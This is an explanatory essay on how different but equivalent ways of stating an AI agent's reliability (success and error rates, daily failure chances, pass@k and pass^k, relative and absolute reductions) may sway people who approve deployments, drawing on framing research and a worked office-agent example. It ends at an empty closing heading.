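# How the wording of reliability figures affects approval of AI deployments

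## Who approves an AI deployment and what figures they see

An AI system usually needs someone's approval before it goes into use. The approver may be a manager or a committee, and rarely has time to watch the system work for long. Instead, the approver reads a few figures, such as how often the system got its test tasks right, how often it failed, and perhaps how it compares with whatever did the job before. The people who report these figures have some freedom in how they word them. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that people can react differently to different descriptions of the same facts. This is called a framing effect, and it may also affect decisions about AI systems.

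A hypothetical office agent, built on a language model, sorts mail, enters invoices and books meetings without a person directing each step. It does 200 tasks a day and fails on 0.5% of them. The older agent it would replace did the same work and failed on 1%. A colleague preparing the papers for the approver could write that the new agent succeeds 99.5% of the time, has an error rate of 0.5%, fails once a day on average, or makes half as many errors as the old one. All four statements are true and based on the same test. Would the approver make the same decision whichever one they read?

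An approver might accept an AI system with a 99.5% success rate but reject the same system if told it fails about once a day, even though the two figures are equivalent at 200 tasks a day. The first sounds close to perfect, while the second sounds like regular work for whoever has to fix the failures. This is a guess, and much depends on who is deciding and exactly what they are deciding.

### Four kinds of approver

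In United States government computing, the person who approves a system is called the *authorizing official*. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as the person who formally takes responsibility for running an information system "at an acceptable level of risk". It defines the matching decision, an authorization, as a management decision to permit operation and explicitly accept the risk. A sign-off on an AI system, the recorded decision to allow its use, is similar. By signing, the approver formally accepts that the office agent will sometimes fail, rather than certifying that it works.

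At the company that develops a model, the person who approves its release can in principle see more than anyone else, because the company holds the raw results and can rerun the tests. Outsiders get a summary in the system card, the report in which a developer publishes test results and safety findings. For agents, the headline figure is usually the average share of tasks completed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that this average does not distinguish an agent that fails on a few predictable kinds of task from one that fails at random, and that it counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file. The office agent's 0.5% could be misfiled newsletters or payments to the wrong supplier. Some developers lack even an average. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies attached to a startup accelerator and found that 25.9%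 had no explicit evaluation criteria and 11.1% relied entirely on user reports after deployment. The sample is small and consists mostly of young companies, but an approver in such a company may have no reliability figure at all.

A hospital or bank that buys a system has its own approver. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) describes these deployers (the term used in European law) as gatekeepers who make their choice before any user meets the system. They often depend on the seller for both the figures and their wording. Their own evidence can be limited. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 more such systems. Three quarters of the interviewed teams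 had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Only 39% of the surveyed practitioners compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Many organisations have therefore never made the measurement needed to support a claim like "half the errors of the old system". The respondents build agents and were reached partly through the researchers' professional networks. Their answers are better evidence of what such organisations measure than of what approvers see.

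Regulators decide on behalf of people who will bear the consequences of failures but have no say in the decision. They often use an acceptance threshold, a level of risk fixed in advance and expressed in a unit they choose. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A supplier who has only counted failures per task must convert that figure before anyone can compare it with the threshold.

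Users also approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. These users see a command with no failure rate attached and may answer hundreds of such requests in a day, so habit probably matters far more than the wording of any statistic. The wording of reliability figures is a problem for developers, buyers and regulators, who judge a whole system at once.

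### What the figures mean

Engineers use "reliability" more strictly than most people do. The standard definition, which *Measuring Agents in Production* takes from the engineering body IEEE, is the probability that a system runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningless without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. "99.5% reliable" alone doesn't meet the standard definition because no period is specified. The office agent's reliability is 99.5% over a single task but about 37% over a working day of 200 tasks, if each failure is independent.

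That gap is the difference between per-task risk and cumulative risk. Per-task risk is the probability that one use of the system fails, which is 0.5% for the office agent. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one failure over a stated number of uses, which is about 63% for a day's work. "One failure a day on average" is a third measure, an expected count. Many days will pass without a failure, and others will have two or three.

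| Way of stating the evidence | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 99.5% |
| Error rate (per-task risk) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average failures in a day of 200 tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | about 87% | about 63% |
| Errors relative to the old agent | – | half |

Success rate and error rate are the shares of cases a system gets right and wrong. They add up to 100% only if every case is counted as one or the other, and with AI agents someone has to decide how to count some cases. Suppose that on a typical day the office agent fails on one of its 200 tasks and hands four more back to a clerk because an invoice lacks a number it needs. Pan and colleagues would count the four as successes, since they regard a system as reliable when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks for help. The error rate is then 0.5%. A manager who wanted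 all 200 tasks finished might count all five as failures, which gives 2.5%. The figures differ because the definitions of failure differ, not because of the wording, and an approver who sees only the percentage cannot tell which definition was used.

The denominator, the set of cases a rate covers, needs the same care. If the office takes on twice the work, the same agent will fail twice a day on average, even though its error rate hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in California, where four companies recorded 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, because the totals don't account for how far each company's cars drove.

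Absolute risk is how often failure occurs out of a stated number of tasks, such as one in 200. Relative risk is one failure rate divided by another. If the new agent fails on 0.5% of tasks and the comparator fails on 1%, the relative risk is a half. The comparator might be the old agent, a rival product or the clerk who used to do the job, and the choice can make the relative figure look good or bad. Compared with a clerk who got one task in 1,000 wrong, the new agent makes five times as many errors.

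A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from stating the same facts in a different form. When the statement describes one property by its good or its bad side, psychologists call this attribute framing, and Hunsicker and colleagues give the stock example of meat sold as 75% lean or 25% fat. The office agent's 99.5% and 0.5% fit this pattern. "Half the errors of the old system" fits it less well, because it adds a comparison with the old system and omits the absolute error rate, which could be half of 1% or half of 40%. An approver who reads only that sentence and decides differently may be responding to different information. A test isolates the effect of wording only if the approver has the full evidence in every version or can work it out.

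### Belief, trust and approval

The wording of a reliability figure could change the approver's estimate of how often the office agent will fail, her trust in the agent, or her approval, which is the act of allowing it into use. The estimate is a belief she can check against the test. Most researchers start from a definition of trust by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) also uses. It describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. People easily confuse belief, trust and approval, in conversation and in research papers, but wording that changes one may not change the others.

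There are good reasons why it might not. An approver can believe the 0.5% completely and refuse, because one of those failures might empty an account. Another can distrust the agent and sign anyway, because a clerk will check every payment. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, make the general point that an agent which is right in 80% of cases is neither ready nor unready on that ground alone; it depends on whether someone can pick out the other 20% and send them to a human, and at what cost. They tested 16 AI systems on audit questions about patients' records. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, yet to meet a common target of 76% with human help the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. An approver could hold practically the same belief about the accuracy of both and still sensibly prefer the slightly less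 accurate one. (The study evaluated systems and workflows. It did not put its figures in front of approvers to see what they would do.)

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that accepting a risk is always a choice between alternatives, so no all-purpose number can express what a society finds acceptable. An error rate of 0.5% may be acceptable if the alternative is the old agent but not if it is a careful clerk. They also warned that people often lack settled preferences about new hazards, and that the values they express may then depend on subtle features of how the question is worded. If that is right, two approvers who agree exactly on how often the agent fails could still disagree about whether that is acceptable because one read about successes and the other about errors.

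Most of the research measures belief and trust, not the decisions people make. Questionnaires are the most widely used measure of trust in automated agents, according to *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024). In a related field, research on how human-like agents affect trust, the review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) counted 46 studies that relied on self-report alone and seven that looked at decisions or behaviour. In five of those seven, people responded to hypothetical scenarios or static representations of an agent without interacting with one. Some researchers treat belief as part of trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), for example, uses a user's estimate of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust in it.

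Studies that record behaviour mostly measure reliance, meaning whether a person follows the system's advice in a given case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, 20 of which used novices as participants. Following a piece of advice is closer to using a system than to approving its deployment, because approval commits an organisation to thousands of answers rather than one.

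This matters because the measures often give different results. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of work on AI systems that explain their outputs, found several studies in which what people reported did not match what they did. Scharowski and colleagues point to an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

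The same split appears in the study closest to the approver's situation. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people, recruited online, to act as a deployer and choose one of three AI systems. Some saw the systems' performance stated as accuracy and others saw it as error. Those who read error rates thought their chosen system less competent and trusted it less, by a little under a fifth of a point on five-point scales, but the wording had no statistically significant effect on which system people chose.

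Even here, participants chose among three systems rather than deciding whether to approve one. The researchers described all three as already in use elsewhere and gave each participant the same wording for all three. A participant could therefore think slightly less of every system and still pick the same one. An approver for the office agent can also turn it down, so a small loss of trust might have shown up in that decision.

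## When two statements of reliability are equivalent

An approver who accepts the office agent after reading one statement but refuses it after reading another shows a framing effect only if the two statements are equivalent, meaning that a reader can calculate each from the other. Readers can convert a few pairs without more information, but most require another number, such as the day's workload or the old agent's error rate, and some also depend on whether failures happen separately or in clusters.

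### Success rates and error rates

On the day the office agent got one task wrong and handed four back to a clerk, a supplier could truthfully report a success rate of 97.5% and an error rate of 0.5%. A reader who saw only the success rate and subtracted it from 100% would get an error rate of 2.5%, five times the supplier's figure. The subtraction gives the supplier's error rate if the supplier counts the four returned tasks as either successes or errors and tells the reader which.

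Runs that break down for outside reasons need the same treatment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of agents doing business tasks, counts a run as unsuccessful if a connected service returns an error or the test crashes. This rule counts every run as a success or a failure, but the error rate then includes faults in other people's software. If 1,000 test tasks produced five mistakes by the agent and 20 network errors, the error rate would be 2.5% under this rule and 0.51% if the testers dropped the 20 broken runs.

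Some tasks come out partly right, such as an invoice with nine of its ten fields correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, describes graders that pass a task only if every check succeeds and others that pass it if a weighted score reaches some threshold. Either way each task ends up as a pass or a fail, so the pass rate and the failure rate can still be converted into each other. They can't be if one counts whole tasks and the other counts parts of tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the share of programming problems a model solves completely from the share of individual checks its programs pass, and avoids the second. If 100 invoices have ten fields each and five fields are wrong in total, 99.5% of fields are correct. That figure doesn't determine the share of invoices without a mistake,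 which is 95% if the wrong fields are on five different invoices and 99% if they are all on one.

### From one task to a day or a year

Call the per-task risk p. The chance that one task goes well is then 1 − p. If failures are independent, so that the outcome of one task has no bearing on any other, the chance that two tasks both go well is (1 − p)², and the chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rest is the cumulative risk:

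cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the office agent's day this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or the 63% mentioned earlier. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) derives the same expression from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of exactly m failures in n independent trials. Under that formula the office agent has no failures on 37% of days, one on 37%, two on 18% and three or more on 8%. The paper also shows how a small difference in yearly risk grows, using two imaginary drugs that harm 1% and 3% of their users each year. Over ten years the risks are 10% and 26%, which few people would guess without calculating them.

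The expected number of failures is simpler: n times p, or 365 over a year of 73,000 tasks. For short runs, the expected count and the cumulative risk are nearly equal, at 0.05 failures and 4.9% over ten tasks. The gap grows with longer runs because a day with three failures adds three to the count but is only one day with a failure.

A reader who knows the 63% and the workload can also calculate the per-task success rate. The chance of a day without failures is 37%, and the 200th root of 0.37 is about 0.995. In practice, this calculation stops working over longer periods. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is 99.9% for the new agent and 99.9999% for the old one. Over a year, both figures round to 100% at any number of decimals a supplier would print, even though the new agent would average 365 failures and the old one 730. An approver who sees only the yearly figure therefore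 learns very little about either agent.

### When failures are not independent

With an error rate of 0.5%, the office agent will average one failure per 200 tasks whether or not its failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 200 tasks is about 63% if failures are independent, but it can be far from that if they aren't.

Suppose that on half of the office's days the invoices come from regular suppliers, and the agent fails on 0.1% of tasks. On the other half they come from new suppliers with unfamiliar layouts, and the agent fails on 0.9%.

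| | Regular suppliers | New suppliers | Average over all days | Formula with p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task risk | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected failures in a day | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 84% | 51% | 63% |

The error rate and the average count match the formula, but the office has at least one failure on 51% of days, not the 63% given by the formula. This is because failures cluster on difficult days, and a second or third failure on the same day doesn't add to the number of days with a failure.

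*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which adapts classical reliability mathematics to AI agents, proves that this holds generally. If repeated trials share a condition that affects their chance of success, the probability that all of them succeed is at least as high as the independence formula predicts, and equals it only if the chance of success never varies. The shared condition might be a common set of instructions, stored data or the difficulty of the task. If this is the only kind of dependence, an approver who applies the formula to an average error rate will therefore overstate the cumulative risk. The variation has to be between days. If every day mixed 100 easy invoices with 100 difficult ones, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% again. The paper suggests comparing the observed frequency of all-success runs with the formula's prediction, since a large gap is a sign that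 the trials were not independent.

A shared fault is the extreme case. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes of its own, but on one day in 200 its login to the accounting system expires and every task fails. The error rate is still 0.5%, and the office should still expect 365 failed tasks a year, but the chance of any failure on a given day is only 0.5%. "Fails once a day on average" is true of both this agent and one that makes scattered mistakes, but it describes this one badly. An office that expects about one mistake a day needs a clerk to check the output, while this office needs a plan for about two lost days a year.

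If we know the error rate but not how failures cluster, the chance of at least one failure in a day could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all of a day's tasks fail together, to 100%, if exactly one fails each day. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calculates a similar limit for a hypothetical caregiver robot with three safety layers that work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all three work at once 79% of the time. Whatever the dependence between them, all three work at once at least 77% of the time. That is a usable guarantee for three layers, but for a day of 200 tasks the same method gives a minimum of 0%.

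### At least one success, or success every time

Developers who run an agent several times on the same task can report the result in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Chen and colleagues used it for code, where a programmer can run the tests and keep whichever version works. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k tries succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for customer service, where each customer needs the agent to succeed.

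For independent tries with a success rate of s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and pass^k is sᵏ. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%, while its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. With ten tries, pass^10 falls to 6% and pass@10 rises above 99.999%. A reader who knows k and that the tries are independent can calculate either figure exactly from the other, even though pass@10 makes the agent look nearly perfect and pass^10 makes it look nearly useless.

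The engineer Marc Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving", because a fairly small k can make almost any system look good. He thinks it suits simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person waiting, but that people who use agents judge them by something closer to pass^k. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual estimates of both figures assume that earlier tries leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. In an office, that is true of a second attempt at labelling an email, but not of a second attempt at a payment if the first sent money to the wrong supplier.

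Converting an average success rate into a figure for repeated tries gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest. Its average is 35%. Squaring that average gives a pass^2 (the chance of succeeding on both of two tries) of 12%, but the correct figure is 19%, found by squaring each task's rate before averaging. For pass@2 (the chance of succeeding at least once in two tries), the average gives 58% instead of the correct 51%. The gap can be far larger with real tasks. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single try and about 25% in all eight tries, whereas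 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately for this reason. On their scale, an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks gets 1, and an agent that solves every task half the time gets 0, though both have a success rate of 50%.

Even for a single task, the testers' choice of estimator matters when runs are few. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a simulated test environment for agents, reports a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17%. The lower figure comes from the estimator that Yao and colleagues recommend, which is the share of all possible sets of eight runs that contain only successes. Here that is one set in 45. Milletarì and Kundu show that, on average over many tests, this estimator is right and the simple power is too high. With only ten runs, neither figure is very reliable.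 Nine successes instead of eight would have raised the 2.2% to 20%, and ten would have raised it to 100%.

### Relative and absolute differences

The standard measures medical researchers use to compare two risks work just as well for comparing the old office agent with the new one.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.5% ÷ 1% | 0.5 |
| Relative reduction | 1 − relative risk | 50% |
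| Absolute reduction | 1% − 0.5% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.005 | 200 |

In medicine, the number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. Here, it is the number of tasks the office must move to the new agent to avoid one failure, which equals the number of tasks the office handles in a day.

Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, divide effect measures into ratios and differences. A ratio alone isn't enough to calculate the two rates it compares. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, illustrate this with statins, which lower the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20%. For a patient with a ten-year risk of 1%, that is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, so 500 such patients must take the drug for one to benefit. For a patient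 with a ten-year risk of 20%, the reduction is 4 points, so only 25 must take it.

Neither an absolute nor a relative reduction is enough on its own to work out the old and new error rates. An absolute reduction of half a percentage point could be from 1% to 0.5% or from 40% to 39.5%. With both measures, dividing the absolute reduction by the relative one gives the old rate (0.5 points ÷ 50% = 1%), and subtracting the absolute reduction from that gives the new rate. CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for medical trials, recommends giving relative measures alongside absolute ones, according to the tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. Being able to work out both error rates is a good reason to do the same for AI systems.

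Ratios also depend on whether they compare errors or successes. The new agent's success rate is 99.5%, up from 99% for the old one, so it makes 50% fewer errors but has only about 0.5% more successes (99.5 / 99 ≈ 1.005). A supplier can call either figure "the improvement". The absolute difference is half a percentage point for both errors and successes.

The period matters as well. Halving the per-task risk halves the expected number of failures over any period but lowers the chance of at least one failure in a day only from 87% to 63%, a relative reduction of 27%. Over a week, the relative reduction is less than 0.1%. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, a paper on heart and kidney trials, warns of a similar confusion. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so a ratio of 0.79 does not mean that 21% fewer patients will have an event by the end of the trial.

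### What a test without failures can establish

A supplier whose agent completed 200 test tasks without a mistake may report a success rate of 100%. This figure accurately describes the test, but as an estimate of how the agent will perform at work, it leaves out how small the test was.

If the true per-task risk is p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher risk would have produced a clean test less than one time in 20. Solving for p gives 1 minus the nth root of 0.05, which for all but very small tests is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a general bound, of which this is the 95% case. Under that bound, about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

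If the new agent completes 200 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.5%, or three failures a day, which is worse than the old agent's 1%. The old agent would itself complete 200 tasks without a failure about 13% of the time. To show that the new agent's error rate is no more than 0.5%, the supplier would need about 600 tasks without a failure, or about 950 with one failure. The number of tasks needed keeps growing as the observed error rate approaches 0.5%.

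The same arithmetic limits what developers can claim about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests in which testers send a model dangerous requests and count the harmful answers. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and existing test sets are large enough for that. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Kaur adds that the prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use, because adding more unrepresentative prompts doesn't strengthen the evidence.

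Testers can easily miscount n, because the rule requires independent trials and ten runs of one task are not ten separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that treating all 400 results as independent understated the uncertainty about performance on new tasks by a factor of almost three. In the office, 60 tasks run ten times each would give 600 results. If the agent either always or never manages a given task, 600 successes count as only 60 successful trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% rather than 0.5%.

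### Which statements convert

The pairs below use the office agent's figures unless the row gives others. "One way" means a reader can calculate the second statement from the first but not vice versa.

| First statement | Second statement | Equivalent? | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% success rate | 0.5% error rate | Yes | Every task counts as a success or an error |
| 0.5% error rate | One task in 200 fails | Yes | Nothing more |
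| 0.5% error rate | One failure a day on average | Yes, with the workload | 200 tasks a day |
| 0.5% error rate | 63% chance of at least one failure in a day | Yes, with the workload | 200 tasks a day and independent failures |
| 0.5% error rate | Practically certain to fail within a year | One way | 73,000 tasks a year; rounding hides the error rate |
| 99.5% of invoice fields correct | 95% of invoices correct | No | How the wrong fields are spread over invoices |
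| 98% pass@3 | 42% pass^3 | Yes, under conditions | Independent tries and tasks of equal difficulty |
| Error rate fell from 1% to 0.5% | Half the errors of the old agent | One way | The old error rate, to go back |
| Error rate fell from 1% to 0.5% | 0.5 percentage points fewer errors | One way | The old error rate, to go back |
| 0.5 percentage points fewer errors | One failure avoided per 200 tasks | Yes | Nothing more |
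| 50% relative and 0.5-point absolute reduction | Error rate fell from 1% to 0.5% | Yes | Nothing more |
| No failures in 600 test tasks | Error rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence | One way | Independent trials; the bound alone hides the test result |
| No failures in 200 test tasks | 100% success rate in the test | One way | The number of test tasks, to go back |

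## Theories of why the wording changes the judgment

An approver can turn a 99.5% success rate into a 0.5% error rate by subtraction, yet the two might lead to different decisions. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on which wording favours a new system and whether an approver who responds to the wording is making a mistake.

### Three kinds of framing

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts framing effects into three types. An explanation that works for one type may fail for another. In the examples below, the old office agent fails 730 times a year.

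| Type | What the wording changes | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute framing | The label on one property of one thing | The new agent succeeds on 99.5% of tasks | The new agent fails on 0.5% of tasks |
| Risky-choice framing | Whether the results of a sure option and a gamble look like gains or losses | Prevent 365 failures for certain, or take a 50% chance of preventing all 730 | Accept 365 failures for certain, or take a 50% chance of all 730 |
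| Goal framing | Whether a message stresses the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting | Approving the new agent will prevent 365 failures a year | Refusing it will leave the office with 365 avoidable failures a year |

Most reliability figures in an approver's papers are attribute frames. The best-known theory of framing, however, comes from research on risky choices.

### Gains, losses and small probabilities

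In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this version, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

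Kahneman and Tversky explained the effect of wording with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people tend to prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths.

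Whether an approver sees an error rate as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point. A new agent's 0.5% is a gain compared with the old agent's 1% but a loss compared with flawless work. The reference point can also be a goal. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, give the example of a politician who aims to cut unemployment from 10% to 8% and therefore sees the current rate as a loss. Similarly, an approver who has promised her board an error rate of 0.1% could be disappointed by an agent that halves the old one's errors.

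The theory predicts that approvers who read about errors will take more risks to avoid a loss, not simply that they will refuse more often. When an office chooses between a well-tested agent and an untried one that might be perfect or terrible, describing reliability in terms of failures should make the untried agent more attractive. The same wording could also help an untried agent when the alternative is a clerk whose work everyone knows.

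Expertise may not protect approvers from this effect. Kuehnhanss and colleagues gave similar problems to 127 students and professionals, few of them public officials. In one problem, about a six-billion-euro bailout of a European country, 75% preferred the sure plan when the outcomes were described as money repaid, and 35% did when they were described as money lost. Among people with at least five years of university study and some work experience, the figures were 77% and 25%. The groups were small, but the results show no sign that qualifications reduced the effect.

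Prospect theory also holds that people don't take probabilities at face value. In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman described the weight a person gives to a probability p with this function:

w(p) = pᶜ / [pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ]^(1/c)

The constant c controls how strongly the weights differ from the probabilities, and at c = 1 they are the same. The 1992 estimates of c for a typical person were 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With c = 0.69, a 0.5% chance of failure has a weight of 0.025, so it influences the decision as much as a 2.5% chance would for someone whose weights equal the probabilities. The old agent's 1% chance of failure has a weight of 0.040. Halving the chance of failure therefore lowers the weight by only 37%.

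This function gives a certain outcome noticeably more weight than a nearly certain one. With c = 0.61, a 99.5% chance of success has a weight of 94%, while a 100% chance has a weight of 100%. An approver who assumed that an agent never fails because it passed all 200 test tasks would therefore give it a large advantage over an agent that failed one of 200, even though such small tests can barely distinguish the two.

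Some caution is needed with these numbers because they come from gambles for money in which no probability was below 1%, although researchers have since estimated a weighting curve for stated AI accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky also warned in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them. The theory doesn't predict whether an approver would treat 0.5% as if it were 2.5% or as if it were zero.

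### What the label brings to mind

Attribute framing involves no gamble, so a change in people's appetite for risk can't explain it. Levin and colleagues traced it to what they call valence-based encoding, in which a good or bad label affects how a person takes in the information. Kreiner and Gamliel's *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* describes this account using the example of 75% success and 25% failure. The success label activates positive associations, the failure label activates negative ones, and these associations bias the evaluation.

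Suppose the approver reads that the office agent has a 0.5% error rate. The word "error" might remind her of a supplier who got paid twice, or of a clerk staying late to fix an invoice. These thoughts lower her opinion of the agent, even if she estimates its failure rate correctly. If this theory is right, the wording should affect her trust in the agent more than her estimate of how often it fails. A milder word should have a smaller effect, so "0.5% of tasks need correction" should lower her opinion less than "0.5% of tasks fail".

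Kreiner and Gamliel contrast this with an attention account, in which a person who reads about failures focuses on them and neglects the successes. If this account is right, making the approver think about the 99.5% of tasks that succeed should weaken the effect. The two accounts are hard to separate because a negative word can both bring bad associations to mind and direct attention to failures. Under both accounts, an agent should look better to an approver who reads its success rate instead of its failure rate, at least when she judges it on its own.

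### Why a tenfold improvement can look tiny

The prediction can reverse when the approver compares two agents. Quattrone and Tversky (1988) proposed the ratio-difference principle in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, under which a given difference between two amounts makes a stronger impression when the ratio between them is larger.

In one experiment, people chose between two economic programmes. The first would lead to 90% employment and 12% inflation, and the second to 95% employment and 17% inflation. Given these figures, 46% of people preferred the second programme. Others read that unemployment would be 10% under the first programme and 5% under the second, with the same inflation rates, and 64% of them preferred the second. The five-point difference looks small between 90% and 95%, but larger between 10% and 5%, where it halves the figure.

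When Kuehnhanss and colleagues repeated Quattrone and Tversky's experiment, 44% chose the second programme in the employment version and 53% in the unemployment version. They concluded that they had failed to replicate the effect, because neither result differed significantly from an even split. But the difference between the versions was in the original direction and half the original size. With 127 participants, the result is compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the original.

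The principle matters most for very reliable systems. If one agent succeeds on 99% of tasks and another on 99.9%, their success rates differ by a factor of only about 1.01 and look almost the same. Their error rates, 1% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of ten. An approver should therefore be more willing to pay extra for the second agent if she reads the error rates than if she reads the success rates.

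The word "error" can therefore hurt a new office agent when the approver judges it alone, because the word brings up bad associations, but help it when she compares it with the old agent, because the new agent's advantage is then easy to see. Suppliers have good reason to talk about errors when they are replacing an older product and about successes when they have no comparator. The choices in Hunsicker and colleagues' study are mild evidence against the principle. Participants had to weigh accuracy against transparency, and those who read error rates were not significantly more likely to choose the more accurate systems.

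Absolute differences can matter even when the ratio stays the same. Burson, Larrick and Lynch found that people distinguish more sharply between options on expanded scales, such as a price per year, than on contracted ones, such as a price per month. The old office agent fails twice a day and the new one fails once, which comes to 730 and 365 failures a year. The ratio is two either way, so the ratio-difference principle predicts that the wording won't change the judgment. If Burson and colleagues' finding carries over to failures, yearly counts should make the new agent's advantage look larger than daily counts do.

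### Judging one task at a time

Narrow bracketing means judging each choice alone when the outcomes will add up. The economist Paul Samuelson told of a colleague who refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Over 100 bets, the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 1,000. Someone who judged each bet alone and disliked losses enough could refuse all 100, even though they would gladly have accepted the series as a whole.

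Approving the office agent means accepting 73,000 tasks a year. If each failure takes up 20 minutes of a clerk's time, the average time lost is six seconds per task, or about 120 hours a year. An approver who thinks about a single task may dismiss the six seconds, while one who thinks about the year will want to know who will do the 120 hours of work. The benefits add up too. If the agent saves two minutes of work on each task, it saves over 2,400 hours a year and is worth having on either view. Bracketing changes the decision only if the approver treats small amounts differently from large ones, for example by rounding them down to zero.

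Looking at one task at a time will make the approver too lenient if she ignores a 0.5% risk, and too strict if she gives it the weight of a 2.5% risk. The 1992 weighting function overweights that small risk but underweights the daily one, giving a 63% chance of at least one failure a weight of only 54%. Theory alone cannot settle which way the wording changes the decision, but experiments have compared per-task and daily figures directly.

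### Is the approver making a mistake?

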